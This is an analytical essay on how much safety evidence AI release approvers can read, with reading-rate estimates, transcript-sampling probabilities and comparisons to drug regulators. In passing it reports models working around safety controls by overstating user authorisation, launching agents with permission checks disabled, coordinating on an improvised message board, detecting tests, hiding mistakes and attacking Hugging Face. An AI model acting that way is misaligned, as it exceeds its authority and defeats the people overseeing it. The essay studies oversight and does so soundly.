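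Only some of those pages concern safety. The usual advice to hospital boards is to spend 20 to 25 per cent of meeting time on quality, which is a rough guide to the share. If directors divide their reading the same way, they read between 18 pages (20 per cent of 90) and 30 pages (25 per cent of 120) about safety.

This last step is the weakest, because it takes a share of meeting time in hospitals and applies it to reading in other organisations. Directors may read a safety paper closely and then discuss it for five minutes, or skip it and rely on the presentation. A director who starts at page 1 and stops after four hours may never reach a safety paper at the back of the pack.

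### Checking the reading rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is about 210 pages long. It has roughly 300 words a page, estimated from the number of characters in its text, so reading 30 pages in an hour means reading about 150 words a minute.

A highly skilled reader manages 300 to 400 words a minute with easy text and 150 to 200 with a difficult textbook, according to Erik Reichle, a reading researcher quoted in Macquarie University's *Please explain*. The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that people have separate reading speeds for different purposes. Brysbaert found no evidence for this, apart from a difference between reading a text and scanning it for particular words, but Carver's figures still give a rough idea of the speed each purpose requires.

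| Kind of reading | Words a minute | Pages an hour, at 300 words a page |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a text, in Dirix and colleagues' experiment | 54 | 11 |
| Memorising, according to Carver | 138 | 28 |
| A difficult textbook, according to Reichle | 150 to 200 | 30 to 40 |
| Ordinary non-fiction, according to Brysbaert | 238 | 48 |
| Skimming, according to Carver | 450 | 90 |

A skilled reader could read thirty pages of a system card in an hour, judging by word count alone. But the card has many charts and tables, which contain few words and take time to interpret.

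The study speed of 54 words a minute is 11 pages an hour, which is also the slowest rate Pantelides allows for. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes 11 to 30 pages an hour a reasonable range. A central value of 20 pages an hour, or 100 words a minute, is close to the speed at which Greene's students read carefully and took notes.

### Why directors do not read for longer

Three to four hours per pack seems low compared with the roughly 240 hours a year that directors report for each board. That total is plausible, since it comes to 20 hours a month. This matches an older PwC survey that Marshall describes in *Directors committing more time and effort*, and is consistent with Pantelides's estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 days of board work a month.

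At 30 pages an hour, a director would need about seven hours and 20 minutes to read an average pack in full. Eight packs a year would take 59 hours, or a quarter of the director's annual time on board work. Directors could read much more of the main pack, but only by giving up some of their other board work.

Committees take up much of the remaining time. Pantelides reports that a committee meets five times a year on average. Suppose a director sits on two committees, each meeting lasts three hours, and each committee pack takes as long to read as a board pack.

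| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Eight board meetings of 3 hours 48 minutes | 30 |
| Reading eight board packs | 24 to 32 |
| Ten committee meetings | 30 |
| Reading ten committee packs | 30 to 40 |
| Travel, training, site visits, calls and everything else | 108 to 126 |

The committee figures are assumptions, but under them a director who works 240 hours a year could have only four hours for each pack. At the largest companies, board and committee papers run to nearly 600 pages a month. Reading them at 30 pages an hour would take about 20 hours, which is all the time an average director spends on the role in a month.

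Directors also can't use free hours in one month to read for a decision the board made the month before. Both figures are rough, so some of the gap between them may be error.

### Three approvers

Approvers have very different amounts of time for a safety decision. Three cases, each with a low, central and high estimate, show how much this affects the number of pages they can read.

The first approver is a part-time director with a full agenda. This director reads for three to four hours and spends 20 to 25 per cent of that time on safety. The central estimate uses the midpoint of each range.

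The second approver sits on a committee deciding on one model release. The reading hours are assumptions, since AI developers do not publish them. The low value is four hours, about what a director spends on an ordinary board pack. The central value is one working day and the high value is two. Two days would take up four-fifths of the hours an average director has for board work in a month.

The third is a full-time approver with a week to decide. The low value is the 17.5 hours a week that Porter and Nohria's chief executives spent working alone. The central value is 30 hours, and the high value is 40 hours, a normal working week with no meetings.

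| Approver | Low (11 pages an hour) | Central (20 pages an hour) | High (30 pages an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time director | 36 minutes, 7 pages | 47 minutes, 16 pages | 1 hour, 30 pages |
| Committee member | 4 hours, 44 pages | 8 hours, 160 pages | 16 hours, 480 pages |
| Full-time approver | 17.5 hours, 190 pages | 30 hours, 600 pages | 40 hours, 1,200 pages |

The estimates range from 7 to 1,200 pages. Both ends are unlikely, because each combines the least or most favourable value of every input. Reaching 1,200 pages would also require reading technical material for eight hours a day without slowing down. The central estimates of 16, 160 and 600 pages are more useful, but still rough.

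The committee member also gains time in the meeting. A meeting on a single release, if it ran as long as the average board meeting, would last nearly four hours, compared with the usual 21 minutes for an agenda item. But speech conveys evidence slowly. Reichle puts ordinary speech at about 120 words a minute, so a manager who spoke for the full 21 minutes would cover the equivalent of eight pages of Anthropic's card. The advantage of a long meeting is that members can ask about what they have read.

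### Reading a real system card

The executive summary of Anthropic's card is four pages long. The sections on risk and safety take up 125 pages, from page 14 to page 138. Most of the rest covers the model's welfare and its scores on tests of general ability.

| Part of the card | At 30 pages an hour | At 20 | At 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary, 4 pages | 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 22 minutes |
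| Risk and safety sections, 125 pages | 4 hours 10 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes | 11 hours 20 minutes |
| Whole card, about 210 pages | 7 hours | 10 hours 30 minutes | 19 hours |

The part-time director's 16 pages could sensibly include the executive summary, two pages of findings on chemical, biological and autonomy risks, three pages on how Anthropic's view of alignment risk has changed, four pages summarising the alignment tests and three pages on problems found during internal use and external testing. A director who read these would know Anthropic's main conclusions but little about how the company reached them, and would have read none of the 14 pages on cyberattacks.

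In a working day, the committee member can read all the risk and safety sections and 35 more pages. With four hours and a slow reading rate, the same person would finish about a third of those sections. The full-time approver can read nearly the whole card on the low estimate. On the central estimate, the approver can read the whole card and about 390 pages of other evidence.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, had 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer reads the card for each new frontier model but skipped parts of this one. Reading all of it at 20 pages an hour would take about 16 hours.

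Approvers may also have to do this reading often. After the release on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), two more models on 9 November. A part-time committee member who read for eight hours before each of the three launches would have spent 24 hours reading in ten weeks. An average director has about 46 hours in ten weeks for all board work.

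These calculations use the published card because outsiders can read it. Approvers decide before the release, and may receive a draft or a different internal report.

### Reading transcripts

A model's tests produce far too many transcripts for any of the three approvers to read in full. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that an automated behavioural audit, Anthropic's main test for misconduct, covered "thousands of simulated scenarios". *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number as roughly 2,000.

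If each scenario produces one ten-page transcript, the full set would be 20,000 pages. At 20 pages an hour, reading it would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Ten pages is a guess, but even two-page transcripts would total 4,000 pages, far more than the full-time approver could read in a week.

On the central estimates, if each skipped the system card, the part-time director could read one or two of these transcripts, the committee member 16, and the full-time approver 60, which is 3 per cent of the set. A committee of five could cover 80 transcripts by dividing them up, but only one member would have read each transcript.

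A small random sample can reveal a common problem but will probably miss a rare one. If a fraction p of transcripts contain the problem, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of transcripts with the problem | Chance of seeing it in 16 | Chance of seeing it in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

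The last row is realistic for some of the behaviour that matters most. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (individual model outputs). An approver would have to read about 7,000 random completions to have even a 50 per cent chance of seeing one example, which would take 350 hours if each were a page long.

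The same approver could learn of these cases from the executive summary in a few minutes, if the monitoring had caught them. An approver who then wanted to see the behaviour itself would do better to ask for the flagged transcripts than to read transcripts at random.

Developers also use AI to review transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of checking an earlier model for signs that it was refusing dangerous tasks or deliberately doing badly at them. Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. If each transcript were ten pages long, a person reading 20 pages an hour would need 500 hours to read the sample.

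### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, and holding the others at their central values, shows how much each affects the number of pages read.

| Approver | Central estimate | Changing only the hours | Changing only the reading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time director | 16 pages | 14 to 18 | 9 to 24 |
| Committee member | 160 pages | 80 to 320 | 88 to 240 |
| Full-time approver | 600 pages | 350 to 800 | 330 to 900 |

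Within these ranges, the estimate for the part-time director depends most on the reading rate. Increasing the share of reading time given to safety from 20 to 25 per cent raises the estimate only from 14 to 18 pages. But the 20 to 25 per cent range comes from hospital meetings and may be far too narrow. A director who gave half of the reading time to safety would read 35 pages of safety material, and one who gave it 5 per cent would read three or four.

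The three approvers differ in how many pages they can read almost entirely because they have different amounts of time. On the central estimates, the full-time approver reads 38 times as many pages as the part-time director at the same reading rate. Going from the slowest rate to the fastest multiplies the pages read by less than three. An organisation that wants its approvers to read more evidence would therefore gain most by setting aside more hours for the decision, and little by looking for faster readers.

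The share of the evidence that an approver reads depends just as much on the amount of evidence. The committee member, who has time to read 160 pages, can read about three-quarters of the card but less than 1 per cent of the transcripts. With twice the hours, the member could finish the card but would still read under 2 per cent of the transcripts.

### Pages read, understood and checked

All these figures count the pages an approver can read, so they are upper limits on how much the approver understands. Actual understanding may be much lower. In Hyönä's experiment, people who read at almost the same speed produced summaries of very different quality.

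In its card, Anthropic reports testing whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run campaigns to manipulate people. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated (too easy to measure the model's full ability) and the targets were simulated rather than human.

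An approver can read that passage in the executive summary in under half a minute. To understand it, the approver needs to know what Tier 2 means and why a high score on a saturated test is hard to interpret. The section on the test begins on page 79 and takes perhaps ten minutes to read.

Checking the result takes even longer. The approver would have to look at some of the simulated campaigns, ask the testers how they set the threshold, and judge whether "inconclusive" is fair or just convenient. That judgment could affect the decision, since someone else might treat the same score as a reason to add safeguards until a better test is ready.

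Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and the card refers readers to the company's August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons. An approver who wants to check that change has a second long document to read.

Pantelides's reading time for an average pack excludes taking notes, checking facts, comparing documents and analysing charts. If checking one important claim takes an hour, which is a guess, a committee member with eight hours who checks three claims has five hours left for reading. That is enough for 100 pages at 20 pages an hour, so the member can no longer finish the risk and safety sections. The part-time director, with 47 minutes, could not finish checking even one claim.

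## Whether approvers should have to read source material

Few people, if any, ask those who approve AI systems to read all of the evidence. Under most proposals, the developer writes a structured summary, someone independent checks it, and the approvers read the result. There are good arguments for making approvers read some source material as well, mainly that people who relied on summaries have missed important things. But given the hours they have, approvers would learn far more from a short core document and a full-time reader of the evidence than from being required to read everything themselves.

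### What people have asked approvers to read

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes a safety case before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and decision-makers such as the board then receive it. The case includes the evidence for its claims, down to the code for running a test, so a director could look at the original material, but the reviewer is responsible for checking it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also describes a safety case as a way to combine the claim, the evidence and the reasoning in one argument that people can assess.

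Amazon's policy comes closer to a duty to read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, quotes Amazon's promise that senior leaders will "review the safeguards evaluation report as part of a go/no-go decision". The promise names a document, but "review" could mean reading every page or listening to a presentation. The document is also a report on the tests, not the test data. The same paper gives Amazon only 10 per cent for having people whose role is to advise and challenge management.

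Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the board's committee "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions on safeguards. Directors could satisfy that wording without reading any test reports.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has complained about the accuracy of the information the board received rather than the amount. She said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", according to Fortune (2024). As a result, she said, directors could not know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports that Bret Taylor, the board's current chair, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues.

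Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote to its directors asking for safety audits by organisations independent of the AI companies. OpenAI said it fully agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, a Turkish press report. Like Toner, the researchers wanted directors to have evidence they could trust, which is different from wanting them to read more of it.

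### Arguments for and against a duty to read

An approver who reads the source material can check the summary against it. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. The journalist Ronan Farrow, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, says she found out by asking for the documentation.

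Both accounts depend on insiders. If the accounts are right, then to discover the error Toner only needed to doubt one claim and be able to get the record behind it, which was probably short. Her experience therefore supports giving directors a right to see source material more than it supports making them read all of it.

A director who reads source material, such as transcripts, may also notice behaviour that a summary leaves out because its author was not looking for it. But the director may not understand what the behaviour means. OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 and did not understand its significance, and a director with less training might well have missed it too.

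A duty to read would also clarify who was responsible. A director who had to read a named document could not later say that nobody had mentioned a risk described in it. Australian courts already expect directors to read a company's accounts before approving them. Opponents can reply that a signature does not prove the signer read the document. The organisations that accepted the Nimrod safety case had not read it properly, and a declaration that they had would not have made the aircraft safer.

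A company could ask each approver to write half a page, in their own words, on how the release could go wrong and which evidence worries them most. This would take perhaps half an hour and reveal more than a signature, although an approver could get an AI tool to write it.

A more serious objection is that approvers may lack the expertise to interpret source material. An alarming sentence in a transcript may be a harmless part of a test, and a reassuring one may come from a model that has detected the test. When European medicines regulators tried analysing data on individual patients, even they found that their staff's expertise was uneven and that they needed more people who understood statistics and programming. A retired general or a former company lawyer on an AI safety committee would need at least as much help. Supporters can answer that a committee may need only one or two expert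 readers.

A duty to read could also make board packs longer. Chris Harrison, who has spent 38 years on the boards and committees of England's National Health Service, writes in *Why board and committee papers fail* (2026) that people who write board papers add detail because they are afraid of being challenged, and often promise more next time when a director asks for more assurance. If directors had to read whatever managers sent, managers could protect themselves by sending everything, making directors responsible for every extra page. A duty to read therefore makes sense only for a document whose contents and length the board controls.

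### Reading everything, a core document or a ranked paper

The reading time each option requires depends on the length of the papers. Suppose a committee has five members who each have eight hours, the central estimate for a committee member, and read 20 pages an hour. The evidence is a 210-page system card and 2,000 ten-page transcripts. The lengths of the core document, the ranked paper and the reader's report are invented.

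| Option | Pages for each member | Hours for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 20,210 | 1,010 |
| Divide everything among the five members | 4,042 | 202 |
| Read a core document | 100 | 5 |
| Read the core document and six random transcripts | 160 | 8 |
| Read a ranked paper | 30 | 1.5 |
| Read a report by a full-time reader | 20 | 1 |

Nobody could follow a rule to read all the evidence. If directors divided the reading, each would still need about five weeks of full-time work and would know no more than a fifth of the evidence. A rule to read everything could also do harm, because directors would get used to signing declarations they knew to be false.

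A core document of 100 pages would leave each member three hours for questions and checking. That is still too long for the part-time director with a full agenda, who can read about 16 pages on safety. The board should decide what the document must include before the tests begin, so that managers cannot drop an item because the result is embarrassing. For example, the board could require every result near or above a danger threshold, every test that staff changed after seeing results, and any objection from the safety team that managers have not resolved.

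A safety case could serve as this document. In the form Buhl and colleagues describe, the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it isn't. The developer also has to state the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch of a case, the developer tries to show that the system's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. A director couldn't confirm that number by reading transcripts, but could follow the argument from the test results to the number and ask about the weakest step.

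Critics think safety cases create false assurance because they are so hard to write or review well. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, and they also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They warn that developers and regulators do not yet have enough capacity to review safety cases. Until they do, a board that receives one cannot assume that anyone has checked it thoroughly.

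Shorter papers would save the most time for the least money, but it matters how managers shorten them. ASIC's doubts about page limits apply especially to safety evidence, because the manager who shortens a paper also chooses what to leave out. ASIC preferred papers that rank the risks, and thought managers should have to tell directors where to look. Its example was a compliance report that discussed risks from the most to the least severe. The committee's chair said the board had worked to get reports written this way. Earlier reports had contained the key information but had not highlighted it.

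Harrison recommends a similar order: first the conclusion, the level of risk and the author's confidence, then the reasons, then supporting detail for anyone who wants it. He suggests checking whether a director who read only the first paragraph would understand the issue. Papers written this way lead to better discussions in his experience, but he is only one director. ASIC did not test whether directors understood the ranked report better than the old one. Still, neither change takes much effort.

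Ranking cannot help with evidence that the author left out, such as the failed valve test at the invented plant East. Someone has to compare the paper with the source material to find it.

### Sampling the transcripts

A committee can make this comparison itself by reading a few randomly chosen transcripts. If a share p of all transcripts contains a problem, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one example is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

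Suppose the model hides a mistake from its user in 20 of the 2,000 transcripts, or 1 per cent. After reading the core document, each of the five members has time for six transcripts, or 30 in total if they all read different ones. The chance that the 30 include at least one example is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the members skipped the core document, they could read 80 transcripts and the chance would rise to 55 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance they would need to read 299 transcripts, which would take 150 hours, or 30 hours per member.

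Even these figures are too favourable, because the formula assumes that members recognise mistakes when they see them, and hidden mistakes are hard to spot. If members noticed only half of them, the chance of finding one in 30 transcripts would fall from 26 to 14 per cent.

Sampling is much better at exposing a badly wrong summary. Suppose the summary gives the problem's rate as 1 per cent of transcripts when the true rate is 10 per cent. A sample of 30 transcripts has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one example, and will include three on average. If the summary were right, the chance of finding three or more would be about 0.3 per cent. A committee that found three would have a very good reason to ask how the developer had counted.

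This works only if the committee, or someone acting for it, picks the transcripts from the complete set. The formula does not apply if managers choose the examples. Drawing the sample after the developer has finished the summary would also help, because the writers would know that any transcript might be read but not which ones.

The committee could improve its chances of seeing a real problem by reading some of the transcripts that the developer's monitoring has flagged. If half of the flagged transcripts contain a real problem, a sample of five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Members should also read some transcripts that were not flagged, because the monitoring may have missed problems in them.

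### Giving approvers more time

Two extra working days would give each committee member 24 hours instead of eight. A member could then read the whole system card and 27 transcripts. Together, the five members could read 135 transcripts, which would give them a 74 per cent chance of finding a problem that appears in 1 per cent of transcripts.

Giving directors more time probably helps somewhat, since companies seem to do worse when their directors are distracted. But none of the studies that found this tested whether directors with fewer duties read more safety evidence.

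Extra days for each launch also add up. At Anthropic's recent pace of three launches in ten weeks, each committee member would need 72 hours, far more than the roughly 46 hours an average director has for all board work in that time. Members would have to give up other work, or the company would have to release models less often.

OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of how models behave during training, already slow its releases, so slower releases are at least possible. Giving the committee a few more days to read might add little to the delay, although every delay has a commercial cost.

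### How drug regulators divide the reading

Drug regulators solve the problem of time by employing people to read the evidence. Turner (2004), who used to review psychiatric drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes its process in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*. A company that wants to use a trial to support an application has to register its plan with the FDA before the trial starts. Afterwards, a team that includes a physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist studies the results, often re-analysing the company's raw data using the methods in the original plan. The team members write long reviews, their superiors write shorter ones, and the FDA then decides whether to approve the drug.

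The senior official who signs the approval also relies on summaries, but government employees write them after working through the data. Turner (2005) explains in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents* that these employees also check whether the company changed its hypothesis after seeing the results.

Reading the source material can considerably change how strong the evidence looks. Turner compares a published article on a slow-release form of the antidepressant paroxetine with the FDA's review of the same evidence. According to the article, three well-designed studies had shown that the drug worked for panic disorder, but the FDA's statistician found only one of them strongly positive.

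| Study | FDA statistician's judgement | p-value on the main planned measure |
|---|---|---|
| First | Strongly positive | Not given by Turner |
| Second | Supportive, because of a secondary analysis (p = 0.039) | 0.38 |
| Third | Clearly negative | 0.33 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Someone who read only the article would not have known that two of the three studies had missed their main target.

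*Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* gives another example. A prominent publication reported that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs, based on six-month results. The original plan had specified one year, and when regulators analysed the one-year results, they could not confirm the benefit. Both examples show what re-analysis can find, but not how often it finds something, because people write about the striking cases.

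European drug regulators long worked without re-analysing trial data. In 2014, Thomas Lang wrote in *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* that the European Medicines Agency based its opinions on assessors' work without electronic data on individual patients. A drug regulator can therefore operate without re-analysis, though Europe may have missed problems without it.

The EMA began testing the American approach in September 2022. Its *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. Of the participants who answered a survey, 83 per cent saw added value in having the patient data from the start. They said the benefits included insights "not apparent in summarised data" and fewer questions to send back to companies. They thought detailed analysis was most useful for complex applications and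 for drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. The EMA found no evidence that the extra work had made assessments worse.

This is the best evidence that any of these options worked, but it is weak. Companies volunteered their data, and participants were judging a project they had worked on. Nobody assessed the same applications with and without the data, so the survey cannot show whether analysing the data led to better decisions. The EMA was satisfied enough to extend the pilot, which had included ten applications by June 2025, according to its *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025).

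The official who signs an approval can overrule staff who have read the evidence thoroughly. PharmaVoice reports that Peter Marks, then a senior FDA official, twice overruled reviewers to approve a gene therapy made by the company Sarepta for a muscle-wasting disease. The reviewers had cited insufficient and conflicting data, and Marks argued that treatments for rare diseases need flexibility. A teenage patient later died after receiving the therapy. The death does not prove that the reviewers were right, because weak evidence of benefit is a different problem from a fatal side effect. But Marks knew from the expert reviews what he was overruling, whereas a director who has only a manager's summary may not know that anyone disagreed.

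### A full-time reader for an AI company's board

AI developers have begun to let outsiders do some of this work. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but not to some secrets, such as the designs of its models, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will have access to training data, test results and behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring has flagged.

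Six people working 30 hours a week for 17 weeks have 3,060 hours, enough to read about 61,000 pages at 20 pages an hour. That is three times the 20,000 pages of transcripts in the earlier example. They will spend much of that time running tests and talking to researchers, so they will read far fewer pages, but a team of this size can at least attempt the work, which a part-time committee cannot. In less than two weeks, three full-time readers could read the 299 transcripts needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem that appears in 1 per cent of transcripts.

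OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Altman promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

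OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for this just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These restrictions are somewhat justified in a public report, but much less so in a report to directors, who already have to keep the company's secrets. A reader working for the board should therefore give the safety committee the full version.

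An FDA reviewer has a much stronger position than any of these assessors. A drug company cannot sell its product until the FDA approves it, while OpenAI invited its assessors and can release models before they finish. A four-month study also cannot keep up with launches a few weeks apart. A board that wanted the same protection would need permanent readers whom the committee appoints and only the committee can dismiss, and a rule that no major release goes ahead without their report. The developer would also have to write down its tests and danger thresholds in advance, so that the readers could tell whether a result was "inconclusive" by the original standard or by one chosen afterwards.

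Such readers would add another layer of summary, and directors might trust it too much. The committee could guard against this by reading the original transcripts behind the reader's most worrying finding, which would take each member an hour or two.

A reader's warning would also have to go to someone able to act on it. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed senior executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. The executives had already received and answered the warning,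 so a duty to read would have changed nothing. An independent reader could have taken it to the safety committee, whose members had no release date to meet and could have asked for a delay.
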